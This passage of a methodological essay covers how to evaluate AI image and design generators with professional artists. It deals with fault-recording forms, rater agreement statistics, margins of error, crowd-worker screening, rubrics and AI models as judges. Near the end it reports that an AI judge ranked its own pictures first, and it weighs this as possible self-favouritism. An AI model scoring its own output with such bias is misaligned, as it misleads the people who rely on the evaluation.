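In the original competition, crowd workers ranked Human B last of nine, an even stranger result. They compared each translation with another English version and did not see the Chinese text, so their lack of expertise wasn't the only problem.

Learning what went wrong is a better reason to ask professionals for a list of an image's faults than telling apart systems of similar quality. Freitag and colleagues argue that listing errors becomes necessary when systems are close in quality. One of their examples is a pair of machine translation systems that were 0.04 apart on the simple scale and further apart in error points. But error points run to 25 and the simple scale only to 6. As a share of the spread across all ten translations, the gap was about 9% on the simple scale and 12% in error points, a small improvement.

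### Why changes to pictures are harder to count

Translation researchers can count changes in words, but pictures have no comparable unit. "Make the pig pink" and "show the room from above" are each one instruction, but the second means redrawing everything. One instruction can also cover several changes. An artist who writes "fix the lighting" may want a softer lamp, a new shadow under the bed and less glare on the window. Another artist might list those separately, and the same picture would then be counted as needing three changes instead of one.

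In *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model list the faults in edited images. They could not compare the lengths of the lists, because the lists repeated a fault in different words, split one fault into several and varied in detail. So they merged the lists for all versions of an image into one and had the model check every version against each item. Researchers could do the same with artists' comments. This takes a second round of work, but a fault that appears in three generators' pictures is then treated the same way each time. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) tests translators for the same kind of consistency.

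The largest difference is that Snover and colleagues' editors produced the corrected sentence, while an artist who lists changes usually doesn't carry them out. A change that sounds simple may fail when someone tries to make it. Chen, Huang and colleagues give examples of image-editing systems that subtly alter a person's hair and skin when told to add glasses, or redraw the background when told to change a car's colour. Their training method reduced change outside the intended area by only 8.4%.

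For *EditInspector*, Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers who had passed a test to examine 783 edits from an existing collection. The edit followed the instruction in 85% of cases. But the workers found significant artifacts in 38% of the edited images and mild ones in another 57%, and they listed an average of six differences from the original. Making one change to an image may therefore create a need for several more.

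### A recording form

A form for artists can combine the useful parts of these methods. The artist judges all the systems' pictures for one prompt before moving to the next, and fills in the following for each picture.

| Field | What the artist records |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Deliver as it is, deliver after changes, or unusable (quicker to start again than to repair) |
| Major faults | Up to five changes without which the artist would not deliver the picture, most serious first |
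| Minor faults | Anything the client would notice but could accept |
| Place | A mark on the picture for each fault, or "missing" or "whole picture" |
| Size of repair | Small (retouch one area), large (redraw an object) or very large (rearrange the scene) |
| Optional improvements | Matters of taste, which do not count |

Each change should have one visible result. For the bedroom picture, "replace the missing chair leg" is a single change, but "fix the furniture" is not. If the same misspelt word appears on three posters on the bedroom wall, the researcher can count it once and note that it recurs. MQM has a similar option to count repeated errors at a reduced rate. If the prompt names a style, the artist should have examples of it. In the study by Eldesokey and colleagues, "unsure" answers about landmarks, styles and named characters or products fell from 63% to 2.5% when annotators could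 see three reference pictures.

Comparing the fields also reveals mistakes. An artist who chooses "deliver as it is" but lists a major fault has made a slip or misunderstood the grades, and the form can immediately prompt them to check their answers.

**Capped counts.** Freitag and colleagues had raters mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the worst five if there were more. A cap saves time, but it gives a picture with twelve faults the same count as one with five. The form should therefore include a box for "more than five". If artists tick it often, the average number of changes is misleading, because the exact number is unknown for those pictures.

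**Unusable images.** Freitag and colleagues gave a hopelessly garbled segment 25 penalty points, the same as five major errors, so it could never score better than a segment with a list of faults. The 2023 artists' rule counts a Lost Cause as five edits. It has the same advantage, but it treats a hopeless picture the same as one that needs five tiny repairs. Leaving unusable pictures out of the average is no better. The example below shows how much the choice matters for two imaginary generators.

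| Result | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver as it is | 60% | 20% |
| One change | 10% | 60% |
| Two changes | 0% | 15% |
| Unusable | 30% | 5% |
| Average changes, unusable = 5 | 1.60 | 1.15 |
| Average changes, unusable left out | 0.14 | 0.95 |

B wins by the first average and A by the second. The researcher can avoid choosing between the averages by reporting the share of pictures deliverable within a given number of changes. A leads by 60% to 20% with no changes, and B leads by 95% to 70% with up to two. A therefore suits someone who wants pictures to use immediately, and B suits a studio with a retoucher.

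**Optional improvements.** Artists need a separate place to record their preferences, or they will list them as faults. The neutral grade in translation assessment serves this purpose. The instructions should ask for the fewest changes that would make the picture deliverable. The practice round should include a plain but acceptable picture, to test whether artists can request no changes to it.

The researcher should include some unlabelled illustrations that people made and clients accepted, to see how many faults the panel finds in them. Zero faults may be an unrealistic standard, since even the best human translation from Chinese averaged 3.43 error points per segment in the study by Freitag and colleagues. The researcher should also pay someone to make the listed changes to a small random sample of pictures, time the work, and show the artists the revised pictures. If the artists then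 ask for further changes, the original counts were too low.

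## Checking whether the professionals agree

A researcher can average a panel's rankings and failure rates even if its members don't agree at all. Before relying on the average, it helps to know how far the raters agreed and how much the result might change with other prompts or artists. Zhu and colleagues had ten designers, in two groups of five, rank four images per prompt, and checked their agreement with three measures that suit any small panel.

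### Tau, majority share and cycles

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. Suppose one designer ranks four posters A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and another ranks them B, A, D, C. Four posters make six pairs. The designers disagree about A against B and about C against D, and they agree about the other four pairs:

τ = (pairs agreed − pairs disagreed) / all pairs = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

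Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and 0 on average for random rankings. For a panel, the researcher averages tau over every pair of raters, so five designers give ten comparisons. Two designers with a tau of 0.33 prefer the same poster in two thirds of pairs of posters, and two with a tau of 0.1 do so in 55%.

Tau measures how much raters disagree but not which pictures they disagree about. Counting votes shows this. The majority share is the share of raters on the winning side of a pair, so with five designers it can be 60% (a 3–2 vote), 80% or 100%. One different designer could reverse a 3–2 vote but not a unanimous one. The average share looks high even for a useless panel, since five people choosing at random would average 69%. (The paper gives 62.5% for random choices, but that is the chance of a 3–2 vote.)

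A panel's majority preferences can also form a cycle, even when each designer has a clear order. If two designers rank three posters A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B, the panel prefers A to B (3–2), B to C (4–1) and C to A (3–2), so no poster beats both of the others. If five designers ranked four posters at random, their majority votes would contain a cycle like this about 21% of the time. A higher rate suggests that the panel contains several groups with conflicting tastes, while a lower rate suggests that the designers share a common order, perhaps a weak one.

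A low rate of cycles doesn't rule out two opposing camps, though. If three designers like sparse layouts and two like busy ones, the three win every vote and no cycle appears. The researcher can find such camps by looking at tau for each pair of designers, which will be high within a camp and low between camps.

One person's choices can form a cycle too, which suggests that the person was careless or that the pictures were too similar to tell apart. Zhu and colleagues found no cycles in their data. If the designers answered all six pairs each time, they were remarkably consistent, because random choices would produce a cycle in 62.5% of sets. But they also write that designers went on choosing "until their ranking was settled", so the software may have inferred some answers from earlier ones. In that case, the lack of cycles wouldn't show that the designers chose carefully.

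### How far the graphic designers agreed

The table shows the results for the designers' nine criteria, with four comparisons at the bottom.

| Criterion or comparison | Average tau | Majority share | Prompts with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested text appears correctly | 0.224 | 76.7% | 6.2% |
| Positions as described | 0.182 | 75.0% | 15.0% |
| Overall preference, layout group | 0.163 | 74.5% | 15.0% |
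| Overall preference, style group | 0.159 | 74.4% | 15.0% |
| Mood and tone | 0.147 | 73.7% | 12.5% |
| Colours as described | 0.144 | 74.1% | 11.3% |
| Visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 73.4% | 8.7% |
| Typography | 0.119 | 73.3% | 7.5% |
| Colour harmony | 0.103 | 72.3% | 13.8% |
| *Photo-style AI images* | 0.302 | 79.0% | 6.0% |
| *Films* | 0.216 | 76.4% | 14.6% |
| *Sushi* | 0.144 | 73.9% | 10.7% |
| *Random rankings* | 0 | 68.8% | 21.1% |

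The designers agreed slightly more often than chance on every criterion. Depending on the criterion, two designers preferred the same image in 55% to 61% of pairs. Across all criteria, 17% of votes were unanimous, 36% were 4–1 and 47% were 3–2. Random choices would have given about 6%, 31% and 63%.

In these votes, a single designer matched the majority of the other four about 60% of the time, counting a 2–2 tie as half a match. Guessing would score 50%. Zhu and colleagues report a higher figure, 74%, because they count the designer's own vote as part of the majority. A study that hired just one of these designers would therefore be a poor guide to what the rest thought of any particular pair.

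The designers agreed most about whether the requested text appeared correctly, which they could check against the prompt. They agreed about half as much on the craft of the lettering, and least on colour harmony. This fits the idea that professionals share standards for checkable things but differ in taste. However, the two groups contained different people and each criterion had its own 80 prompts, which may explain some of the differences. Chance alone would move an average over 80 random rankings by about 0.03 in either direction, so the order of neighbouring rows means little.

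All nine cycle rates were below the 21% expected from random rankings, four significantly so. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this rules out factions, which is too strong because two factions need not produce cycles. Their other evidence points to one unusual designer in each group. In the style group, the pair with the lowest tau included the same designer on all five criteria. In the layout group, it included the same designer on three of the four criteria.

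Zhu and colleagues suggest giving such designers less weight or collecting a second round of ratings, rather than excluding them. But weighting designers by how much they agree with the others rewards conventional taste, and the outlier may be the only one who noticed something. A safer check is to recalculate the ranking of the generators five times, leaving out a different designer each time. If the same generator always comes first, the unusual designer doesn't affect that conclusion.

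### Why the photo raters agreed more

The comparison figures come from existing datasets, from which Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew four items and five people so that the numbers of items and judges matched. In one dataset, about 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. In another, film viewers had given star ratings to popular films. The photo-style images came from the test set of *Human Preference Score v2*, in which ten people judged images from nine generators for each of 400 prompts.

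On this comparison, professional designers agreed about graphic design roughly as much as the public agrees about films and sushi, and less than ordinary annotators agreed about photo-style images. Agreement depends heavily on the pictures, so this doesn't show that the designers were worse judges. Suppose every set of four posters includes one with a garbled headline, and all the raters put it last but order the other three at random. They agree on the three pairs that include the garbled poster, so their average tau is 0.5. That is far above any figure in the table, even though the raters only needed to be able to read the headline.

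The systems that made the photo-style images probably differed more in quality than the ones the designers judged. They were older generators, and although Zhu and colleagues kept only the four best of the nine, the average ranks of the first and fourth were still a full place apart. The designers compared four strong models, all released between December 2025 and February 2026. When images are closer in quality, taste has more influence on their order.

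The questions also differed. The photo annotators judged whole images, while most of the designers' criteria isolated one quality, such as colour harmony, on which two good posters may do equally well. Crowd workers agree less about some questions than others. For *PainterBench* (2026), they rated simple drawings, most of them by AI systems. Their agreement, measured by alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.40 on how recognisable a drawing was and 0.25 on how creative its idea was. An earlier group of raters had reached 0.40 on creativity with a different set of drawings.

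To find out whether designers agree with each other less than the public does, a researcher would have to show both groups the same posters and ask the same question. Trained writers and general readers did judge the same passages when they compared AI and human prose, and the writers agreed with each other far more than the readers did.

### Twenty designers and six hundred app screens

Peng and colleagues had 20 interface designers each judge the same 600 pairs of app screens, a larger panel than Zhu and colleagues used. On average, two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time (alpha 0.25).

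Twenty designers judged each pair, enough to show how contested it was. The paper reports that 28.5% of comparisons had a "pair-wise disagreement rate" of 96% or more. Taken literally, this is impossible, because even a 10–10 vote puts only 53% of the possible pairs of designers on opposite sides. The figure makes sense if 100% means an even split, in which case 96% or more means a vote of 12–8 or closer. Random choices would produce votes that close about 74% of the time. On that reading, most pairs had a majority of at least 13–7, even though any two designers often disagreed.

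The designers also rated how strong each preference was. When answers had to match in both direction and strength, agreement fell to 38.6% and alpha to 0.10. "Much better" made up about a quarter of all answers, but some designers hardly used it and others used it nearly every time. Scoring "much better" as two points and "better" as one would give the designer who used "much better" most often nearly twice the influence of the one who used it least. Counting only which screen each designer preferred avoids this imbalance.

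The strength of preference was still informative when averaged over the whole panel. Designers used "much better" most often for the types of screen where they agreed most about which screen was better. They chose the same screen 72% of the time for forms, where people mostly want clear fields and an obvious button, and 54% to 57% of the time for login pages, media players and camera screens.

When the designers were closely divided over a pair, they gave much the same written reasons, such as a clean layout, a prominent main button and a modern look, but weighted them differently. On a screen from a Bible app, some liked the decorative pictures and others wanted a plainer page that kept attention on its function. Some praised a camera screen with a single capture button, while others thought very sparse screens lacked features. An AI model sorted these explanations into themes, so the details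 matter less than the general pattern.

Another part of the study gives better evidence that the designers' tastes really differed. Peng and colleagues trained models to predict which screen a particular designer would choose. Models trained on that designer's own choices did better than models trained on the whole panel's, even though the panel provided 20 times as many examples. A model can't learn purely random errors, so at least some of the disagreement must have come from stable personal preferences.

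### When disagreement is the finding

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins and colleagues argue that researchers should report disagreement like this rather than try to remove it. They separate convergence, where professionals apply a shared standard, from divergence, where several opinions can be right at once. An AI company could apply this distinction by making sure its model always gets right what professionals agree on, such as legible text, and lets the user steer what professionals disagree on, such as mood.

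Average scores can hide disagreement that the company needs to know about. For one ad image, professionals' scores ranged from 2 to 5 for usability and from 1 to 4 for visual appeal. An image that everyone found mediocre could have the same averages, but only the first image might delight a client with the right taste.

Hopkins and colleagues expected professionals to agree most about whether an output followed the prompt, less about usability and least about visual appeal. They report that agreement was consistently higher on following the prompt than on visual appeal. However, they publish agreement figures for stages of work and individual models but not for each criterion, so readers can't tell how large the difference was.

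For ad images, agreement (Kendall's W) rose from 0.345 when professionals were looking for ideas to 0.436 for mockups and 0.549 for final corrections. For landing pages, it fell from 0.484 to 0.293, then rose to 0.333. Five raters who ordered the outputs at random would average 0.2, so the lowest of these figures is only a little above chance. The team attributes the rise for ads to the growing importance of checkable details such as typography, and the fall for landing pages to the models' improvement, since every page eventually worked and the professionals could rank them only by taste. Both explanations are plausible, but because together they can account for either a rise or a fall, they need a test in which the researcher predicts the direction beforehand.

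The alphas for individual models are harder to interpret. When professionals were looking for ideas for landing pages, Claude Opus 4.6 won 80% of its comparisons, so they largely agreed that it was best. Yet the alpha for its scores was −0.06. This alpha apparently measures whether raters agreed about which of Claude's pages were better than its others. If all the pages were good, raters had few differences in quality to agree about. With about six outputs per model at each stage, the alphas also vary widely. For brand images, the alpha for Flux 2 Max went from 0.135 to 0.770 to 0.343.

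The main objection to treating disagreement as information is that some of it is error. The English teachers who discussed their disputed scores found that about a fifth of the disputes were lapses. Hopkins and colleagues use low agreement as their main sign that a question is a matter of taste, although they also look at the written reasons. Low agreement alone can't distinguish careless raters from raters with strong and varied tastes.

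A study also has to give a usable answer. A publisher choosing one image generator for the whole office needs a single recommendation, and a researcher who reports that version 2 beats version 1 needs a result that would hold up with a second panel. Contra, the network where Hopkins and colleagues did their work, now publishes a single ranking, Contra Labs and BenchFlow's *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026), which orders AI models by blind votes on real client briefs. The top system, listed as Gestalt, won 90% of its votes, with a 95% interval of 86% to 92%. Human-made designs won 74% (71% to 78%), while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each won 73% (69% to 76%). Gestalt's lead is clear, but the intervals for the next three overlap, so their order could easily change.

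These two positions are compatible if the researcher measures each rater's consistency. Each artist can judge about 40 pairs a second time, a few days later and with the sides swapped. An artist who makes the same choice 90% of the time but agrees with colleagues only 60% of the time has a consistent taste that the others don't share. If the artist repeats only 60% of the choices, the disagreement with colleagues is mostly noise. Forty repeats are enough to tell these cases apart, since the margin of error at 90% consistency is about nine points.

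### The margin of error on a failure rate

Agreement among raters doesn't show whether a difference between two systems is larger than chance would produce. In the 2023 metaphor study, three artists judged pictures for 100 metaphors. They rated DALL·E 2's pictures Lost Causes in 50 of 300 verdicts (16.7%) when it was given the bare metaphor, and in 18 of 300 (6.0%) when it was given a fuller description.

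If all the verdicts are independent, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.167 × 0.833 / 300 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 300) = 0.050

The gap is therefore 10.7 points, plus or minus 5.0. But three artists judging the same bad picture will often all reject it, so their verdicts aren't independent evidence about the system. If the artists always agreed, the second and third verdicts would add nothing, and each system would have only 100 independent results, one per prompt. Replacing 300 with 100 in the formula gives a margin of 8.7 points.

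The appropriate margin depends on how closely the artists' verdicts match. For three artists, it equals the smaller margin multiplied by √(1 + 2r), where r is the correlation between two artists' verdicts on the same picture. A correlation of 0.5 would give a margin of about 7.1 points. The fuller description reduces failures under any of these assumptions. The other differences between neighbouring systems in that study are much less certain.

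| Systems compared | Lost Causes | Gap | Margin, 300 independent verdicts | Margin, 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion: metaphor only, description | 95, 70 | 8.3 | ±7.1 | ±12.3 |
| Stable Diffusion: description, description and grammar | 70, 55 | 5.0 | ±6.5 | ±11.2 |
| Stable Diffusion with description and grammar, DALL·E 2 with metaphor only | 55, 50 | 1.7 | ±6.1 | ±10.5 |
| DALL·E 2: metaphor only, description | 50, 18 | 10.7 | ±5.0 | ±8.7 |

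All these margins are calculated as if the two systems' pictures were unrelated, but the same artists judged both systems on the same metaphors. Some metaphors are hard to draw, so both systems will tend to fail on them, and those shared failures cancel out in the comparison. The published totals don't show how many failures were shared, but they do limit how many there could have been.

Suppose that whenever an artist rejected a picture made from the fuller description, they also rejected the one made from the bare metaphor. The 18 shared failures would then not help show which system is better, leaving 32 cases that all favour the description. If the verdicts are otherwise independent, the margin of error would shrink from 5.0 to 3.5 points. If the two systems never failed together, 50 cases would favour the description and 18 the bare metaphor, and the margin would be 5.3 points. Paired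 data would show where the study falls between these limits.

A researcher who has the individual verdicts can deal with both problems at once by resampling (the bootstrap). A computer draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all three artists' verdicts on both systems with each prompt, calculates the gap between the systems, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the gaps is the interval to report. Because each prompt's verdicts stay together, the interval allows for artists who agree and for prompts that are hard for both systems.

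### Three artists and artists in general

Resampling the prompts shows how the result might change with other metaphors, but not how it might change with other artists, because the same three people appear in every sample. Even if they judged more pictures, the result would still reflect only those three artists' opinions.

Suppose the gap in failure rates was 4 points for one artist, 10 for another and 18 for the third. The average is still 10.7, but if the artists are a random sample of their profession, the usual 95% interval for the profession's average is plus or minus 17 points, so the true gap could be zero. The interval is this wide because three people are weak evidence of how much artists vary. Ten artists with the same spread would give a margin of about 5 points.

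A simpler calculation leads to the same conclusion. If artists in general were evenly divided between two generators, three artists would all favour the same one a quarter of the time, five would do so about 6% of the time, and six about 3%. Even a unanimous panel therefore needs at least six members to show a preference among artists in general at the conventional 5% significance level, and a panel that isn't unanimous needs more.

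No formula corrects for how the panel was recruited. Adding ten more designers from the freelance network that Zhu and colleagues used would narrow the margin of error, but the result would still describe only designers who join such networks.

A small panel is still useful. Three artists can discover that a generator keeps taking a metaphor literally and putting a pig in the bedroom, and they can compare two versions of a system closely enough to guide its developers. A report of their judgments should say "these three artists preferred" and give each artist's figures beside the average.

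### More prompts or more raters

A second artist's verdict on the same prompt costs about as much as a verdict on a new prompt, but the new prompt usually adds more information about the systems. The table shows how many independent verdicts 300 collected verdicts are equivalent to, depending on how strongly two artists' verdicts on the same picture correlate.

| Design | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.5 |
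|---|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, 1 artist each | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 100 prompts, 3 artists each | 300 | 200 | 150 |
| 60 prompts, 5 artists each | 300 | 150 | 100 |
| 30 prompts, 10 artists each | 300 | 92 | 55 |

The more the artists agree, the less a second opinion on the same picture adds. If agreement is high, ten artists could each take 30 of the 300 prompts and judge every system's picture for those prompts, rather than one artist judging all 300.

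Researchers can't measure agreement about individual pictures if no two artists see the same one. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare images from 14 generators, with one person per pair of images. They calculated alpha for each generator's ratings, not for each pair of images. It was well above zero, which suggests that the raters broadly agreed about which generators were good, but not whether two of them would have chosen the same image. The team also compared some of the ratings with those of college students, which is a more informative check. Kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.7, depending on which quality was judged.

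A workable rule is to hire enough artists to support the claim, have all of them judge a small shared set of prompts, and spend the rest of the money on new prompts with one artist each. A claim about artists in general needs at least six artists and preferably ten. To rank the same number of picture sets as the three artists did in 2023, which was 300, ten artists could each judge 20 shared prompts and 10 of their own. That would cover 120 prompts instead of 100 and reflect the taste of ten people instead of three. The researcher should give each prompt equal weight when averaging, because the shared prompts have ten rankings each and would otherwise dominate the result. The extra cost is in recruiting seven more people and giving them a practice round.

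A pilot can refine the split between artists and prompts. The researcher works out the gap between two systems separately for each artist and then for each prompt. If the gap varies widely between artists, with some even favouring the other system, it is better to pay for more artists. If it is similar for all the artists but changes from prompt to prompt, it is better to pay for more prompts. Either way, halving the margin of error takes four times as much data. Two of the Stable Diffusion systems were 5 points apart, and measuring a gap of that size to within 5 points might take about 500 prompts if the artists nearly always agree.

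The rule changes when the study needs a verdict on each picture, for example to pick the best illustration for a book or to build a set of reliable examples. New prompts don't help with that, so each picture needs several raters. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable their average is:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the reliability of a single rater, for which alpha is a reasonable estimate. *PainterBench* collected an average of 12 ratings per drawing on each question. With an alpha of 0.25 for creativity, the average of 12 ratings has a reliability of 0.80. Three raters would reach only 0.50, and five 0.63. If the professionals' alpha is no higher, a panel of three can compare two generators over many prompts but can't reliably choose the best picture for any one prompt.

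## When cheaper judges can help

A developer who changes an image generator every few weeks can't assemble ten artists to judge each version. The cheaper options are crowd workers who have passed a test, non-experts with a detailed list of criteria, and AI models. Whether any of them can replace artists depends on the images and the question the judges are asked, so the developer has to test them on a sample that professional artists have also judged.

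### Selecting crowd workers

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) screened Mechanical Turk workers to find good judges of text summaries before giving them any real work. They began with 200 workers in the United States who had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. The workers studied definitions and examples, then answered six yes-or-no questions about each of three summaries, such as whether everything in the summary came from the article. Sixty-two failed a simple check that they had read the instructions. Only 26 of the 200 passed, eight with no mistakes and 18 with one. The team then offered those 26 about an hour of further rating, and 12 finished it.

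Eight of the 12 later completed a longer task, scoring how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Their alpha was 0.534, compared with 0.080 for 276 unselected workers. Dropping the unselected workers who worked too fast or did very little hardly changed the 0.080. The whole selection process cost $514, or about $43 for each worker who passed.

The selected workers agreed with each other, but there is no good evidence that they agreed with experts. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between their scores and the experts' was 0.03. The 95% interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be strong or even negative. An interval that wide is typical of about ten items, which makes this check much less precise than a check on 50 questions should be. On the same sample, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' (95% interval 0.41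 to 0.96).

A researcher could select judges of pictures in a similar way, using pairs on which every artist made the same choice. If the test has 20 pairs and the pass mark is 16, someone who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of passing. But such a test contains only clear cases, so the workers who pass still need to judge an ordinary sample of pictures. People who notice a garbled headline may have quite different taste from an artist's when the headline is fine.

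### Giving non-experts a rubric

A rubric, which is a list of criteria with rules for scoring them, can convey some of what experts know, but its users may not interpret it as intended. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held workshops with blind and low-vision people in Britain and with residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Participants discussed what a picture of a familiar object had to get right, and the team turned their answers into yes-or-no criteria. A picture passed only if it met every criterion for its object.

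For each object, the researcher who had led the workshops applied the rubric to 50 AI-generated images. A colleague who hadn't worked with the participants then did the same, and so did GPT-4o. The table shows how often the colleague and GPT-4o each reached the same final verdict as the workshop leader. The last column shows how often a judge who rejected every image would have agreed with the leader.

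| Object | Accepted by workshop leader | Colleague agreed | GPT-4o agreed | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 64% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 88% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 92% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 94% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 94% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |

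Most of these percentages look high because most of the pictures were bad. On five of the six objects, a judge who rejected every picture would have done at least as well as GPT-4o. The guide cane is the most informative case because the workshop leader accepted a fair share of its pictures. On that object, the colleague did little better than a judge who rejected them all.

Some disagreements came from careless wording. One criterion required the cane to have "sections that are a white color". The colleague took this to mean at least two white sections, while the workshop leader would have accepted one. Changing the text to "at least one section" would fix that. Other criteria depended on conversations that the colleague hadn't heard. The rubric for the saree, a white garment with a gold border, ruled out "heavy embellishment". Workshop participants had said that a patterned border was fine,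 but the colleague rejected any embellishment. The colleague and the workshop leader agreed on this criterion for only 58% of the pictures.

An artists' rubric would probably have the same problem with phrases such as "too busy" or "clumsy lighting". It helps to have a non-expert try the rubric on a few dozen pictures and explain each verdict to one of the artists, so the artist can catch misreadings before the wording is final.

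GPT-4o agreed with the workshop leader 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether braille dots formed valid characters. It is now an old model, and newer ones may well read the pictures better. But an overall agreement rate of 82% for braille notetakers would still obscure a failure on the feature that blind participants cared about.

### Nine automatic judges and ten designers

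Zhu and colleagues tested nine automatic judges on the logos, posters and other designs that their ten designers had compared. Six were general AI models that can interpret images and whose weights anyone can download. Each model received the designers' brief, a description of the criterion and two images, and chose one of the images. The other three were programs that score an image. Two of them, HPSv2.1 and PickScore, were trained on people's preferences between generated images, while LAION-Aesthetic scores an image without using the prompt.

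On average across the nine criteria, these judges agreed with the majority of five designers on 49.9% to 54.3% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. HPSv2.1 did best, even though it was trained mostly on the preferences of non-designers.

The general AI models often chose by position. Zhu and colleagues showed them each pair in both orders and gave half a point when the two answers conflicted, which happened on 44% to 87% of pairs, depending on the model. One of the smallest models, Qwen3-VL-4B, chose the same position both times on 78% of pairs but matched the designers on 63% of the rest. A researcher could use only the consistent answers and have people judge the other pairs. This would save little with a model like Qwen3-VL-4B, and its consistent answers may come mostly from easy pairs.

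Results also varied by criterion. HPSv2.1 matched the designers on 59.0% of pairs for mood and tone but only 48.7% for visual hierarchy. LAION-Aesthetic matched them on 54.7% of pairs for visual hierarchy and 41.1% for whether the requested text appeared correctly. The second result is expected, because the program isn't given the request. Each of these figures comes from 480 pairs, so its margin of error is at least 4.5 points.

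The team also trained a small model on the designers' own choices. It reached 61.1%, close to the roughly 60% that a single designer scores against the other four. The paper reports 74.1% for a single designer, but that figure includes the designer's own vote in the majority.

The lower figure follows from how the votes split. On a unanimous pair (17.3% of the total), the designer always matches the other four. On a 4–1 pair (36.1%), four of the five designers do. On a 3–2 pair (46.6%), taking out someone from the larger side leaves a 2–2 tie, which counts as half a match, and taking out someone from the smaller side leaves a 3–1 majority for the opposite choice. The average for those pairs is 3/5 × 0.5, or 0.3. Overall:

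0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 0.60

The trained model should be scored against the same four-person majorities. That score can be calculated from how often the model matched the full panel, which was on 65.3% of unanimous pairs, 60.0% of 4–1 pairs and 60.2% of 3–2 pairs.

| Votes of the other four designers | Share of cases | Fifth designer agrees | Trained model agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
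| 4–0 | 24.5% | 71% | 64% |
| 3–1 | 47.5% | 61% | 60% |
| 2–2 (counted as half) | 28.0% | 50% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 60% | 58% |

So the trained model is about two points behind a designer, not 13, and HPSv2.1 is about six points behind, not 20. These gaps are small more because the designers agreed so little than because the judges were good. A designer beats guessing by only ten points on these pairs, so neither a designer nor the model reliably predicts what the rest of the panel would choose. Relative to a designer, the model is weakest on pairs where the other four designers all agreed, and a wrong answer is hardest to defend on those pairs. The model may also have partly learned which of the four generators these designers liked, which wouldn't help it judge images from a fifth.

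### Frontier models as judges

None of those nine judges was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models available. *PixelBench* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to judge pixel art, in which the artist chooses the colour of every square on a small grid. Twelve AI models made the pictures by writing drawing programs for 100 tasks, such as a seaside scene or a character throwing a punch. Ten people with professional art backgrounds, mainly in art and game design, ranked the 12 results for every task. GPT-6 Astra saw one result at a time and scored it from 0 to 100.

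The human benchmark here is fair because the team compared each rater, and then the AI judge, with the average ranking of the other nine raters. The raters' agreement with that ranking (Kendall's tau) ranged from 0.465 to 0.649, with an average of 0.578. GPT-6 Astra's was 0.554, higher than that of three of the ten raters. Ignoring ties, GPT-6 Astra ordered about 78% of pairs the same way as the average ranking, compared with 79% for the average rater.

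The instructions made some difference. Agreement with all ten raters was 0.528 when the prompt asked only for an overall score, and 0.557 when the team added a thin margin around the picture, criteria for each type of subject and a reference image. The team had chosen the wording using earlier pictures, so it had not tuned the judge to the test answers. However, most of the raters saw the same reference images, which may have brought their rankings slightly closer to the judge's.

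Changing the judge mattered more. With the same instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, set to low reasoning effort, reached 0.494 and beat one of the ten raters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 0.413 and beat none. But when the team averaged the scores over all the tasks, DeepSeek's ranking of the 12 models correlated at 0.958 with the human ranking, the same as GPT-6 Astra's. Claude Opus 5's ranking correlated at 0.825, partly because it placed Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash eighth, while the raters placed that model second. As with the crowd's story ratings, mistakes on single items can largely cancel out in an average if they don't favour or penalise particular systems.

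GPT-6 Astra was also one of the 12 contestants, and as a judge it ranked its own pictures first. Nine of the ten raters and the other two AI judges also ranked Astra's pictures first, so favouritism probably didn't decide the winner, though it could have affected the size of the lead.

*PixelBench* was an easier test than the one Zhu and colleagues set. Its contestants ranged from strong to weak, with average human ranks from 3.34 to 10.47, and the typical tau between two raters was 0.459. For the graphic designers, the highest figure on any criterion was 0.224. It is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra would do as well on four good posters, but the designers' choices are public, so a researcher could test this cheaply.

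Another recent test, *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), also covered a wide range of quality. It had 11 AI models design app screens in Figma, a professional design program. Three AI judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored the designs on 22 criteria, and professional designers chose between pairs without knowing which model had made them. The design the professionals chose also had the higher AI score in 76.6% of comparisons. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two designers would agree, and some of the pairs must have been easy, since the best model won 78% of its comparisons and the worst 14%. In the middle of the ranking, Fable 5.1 came fifth by AI score but joint eighth by the designers' choices. However, the designers showed little preference among the models there, as five of them won between 46% and 50% of their comparisons.

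### Where AI judges go wrong

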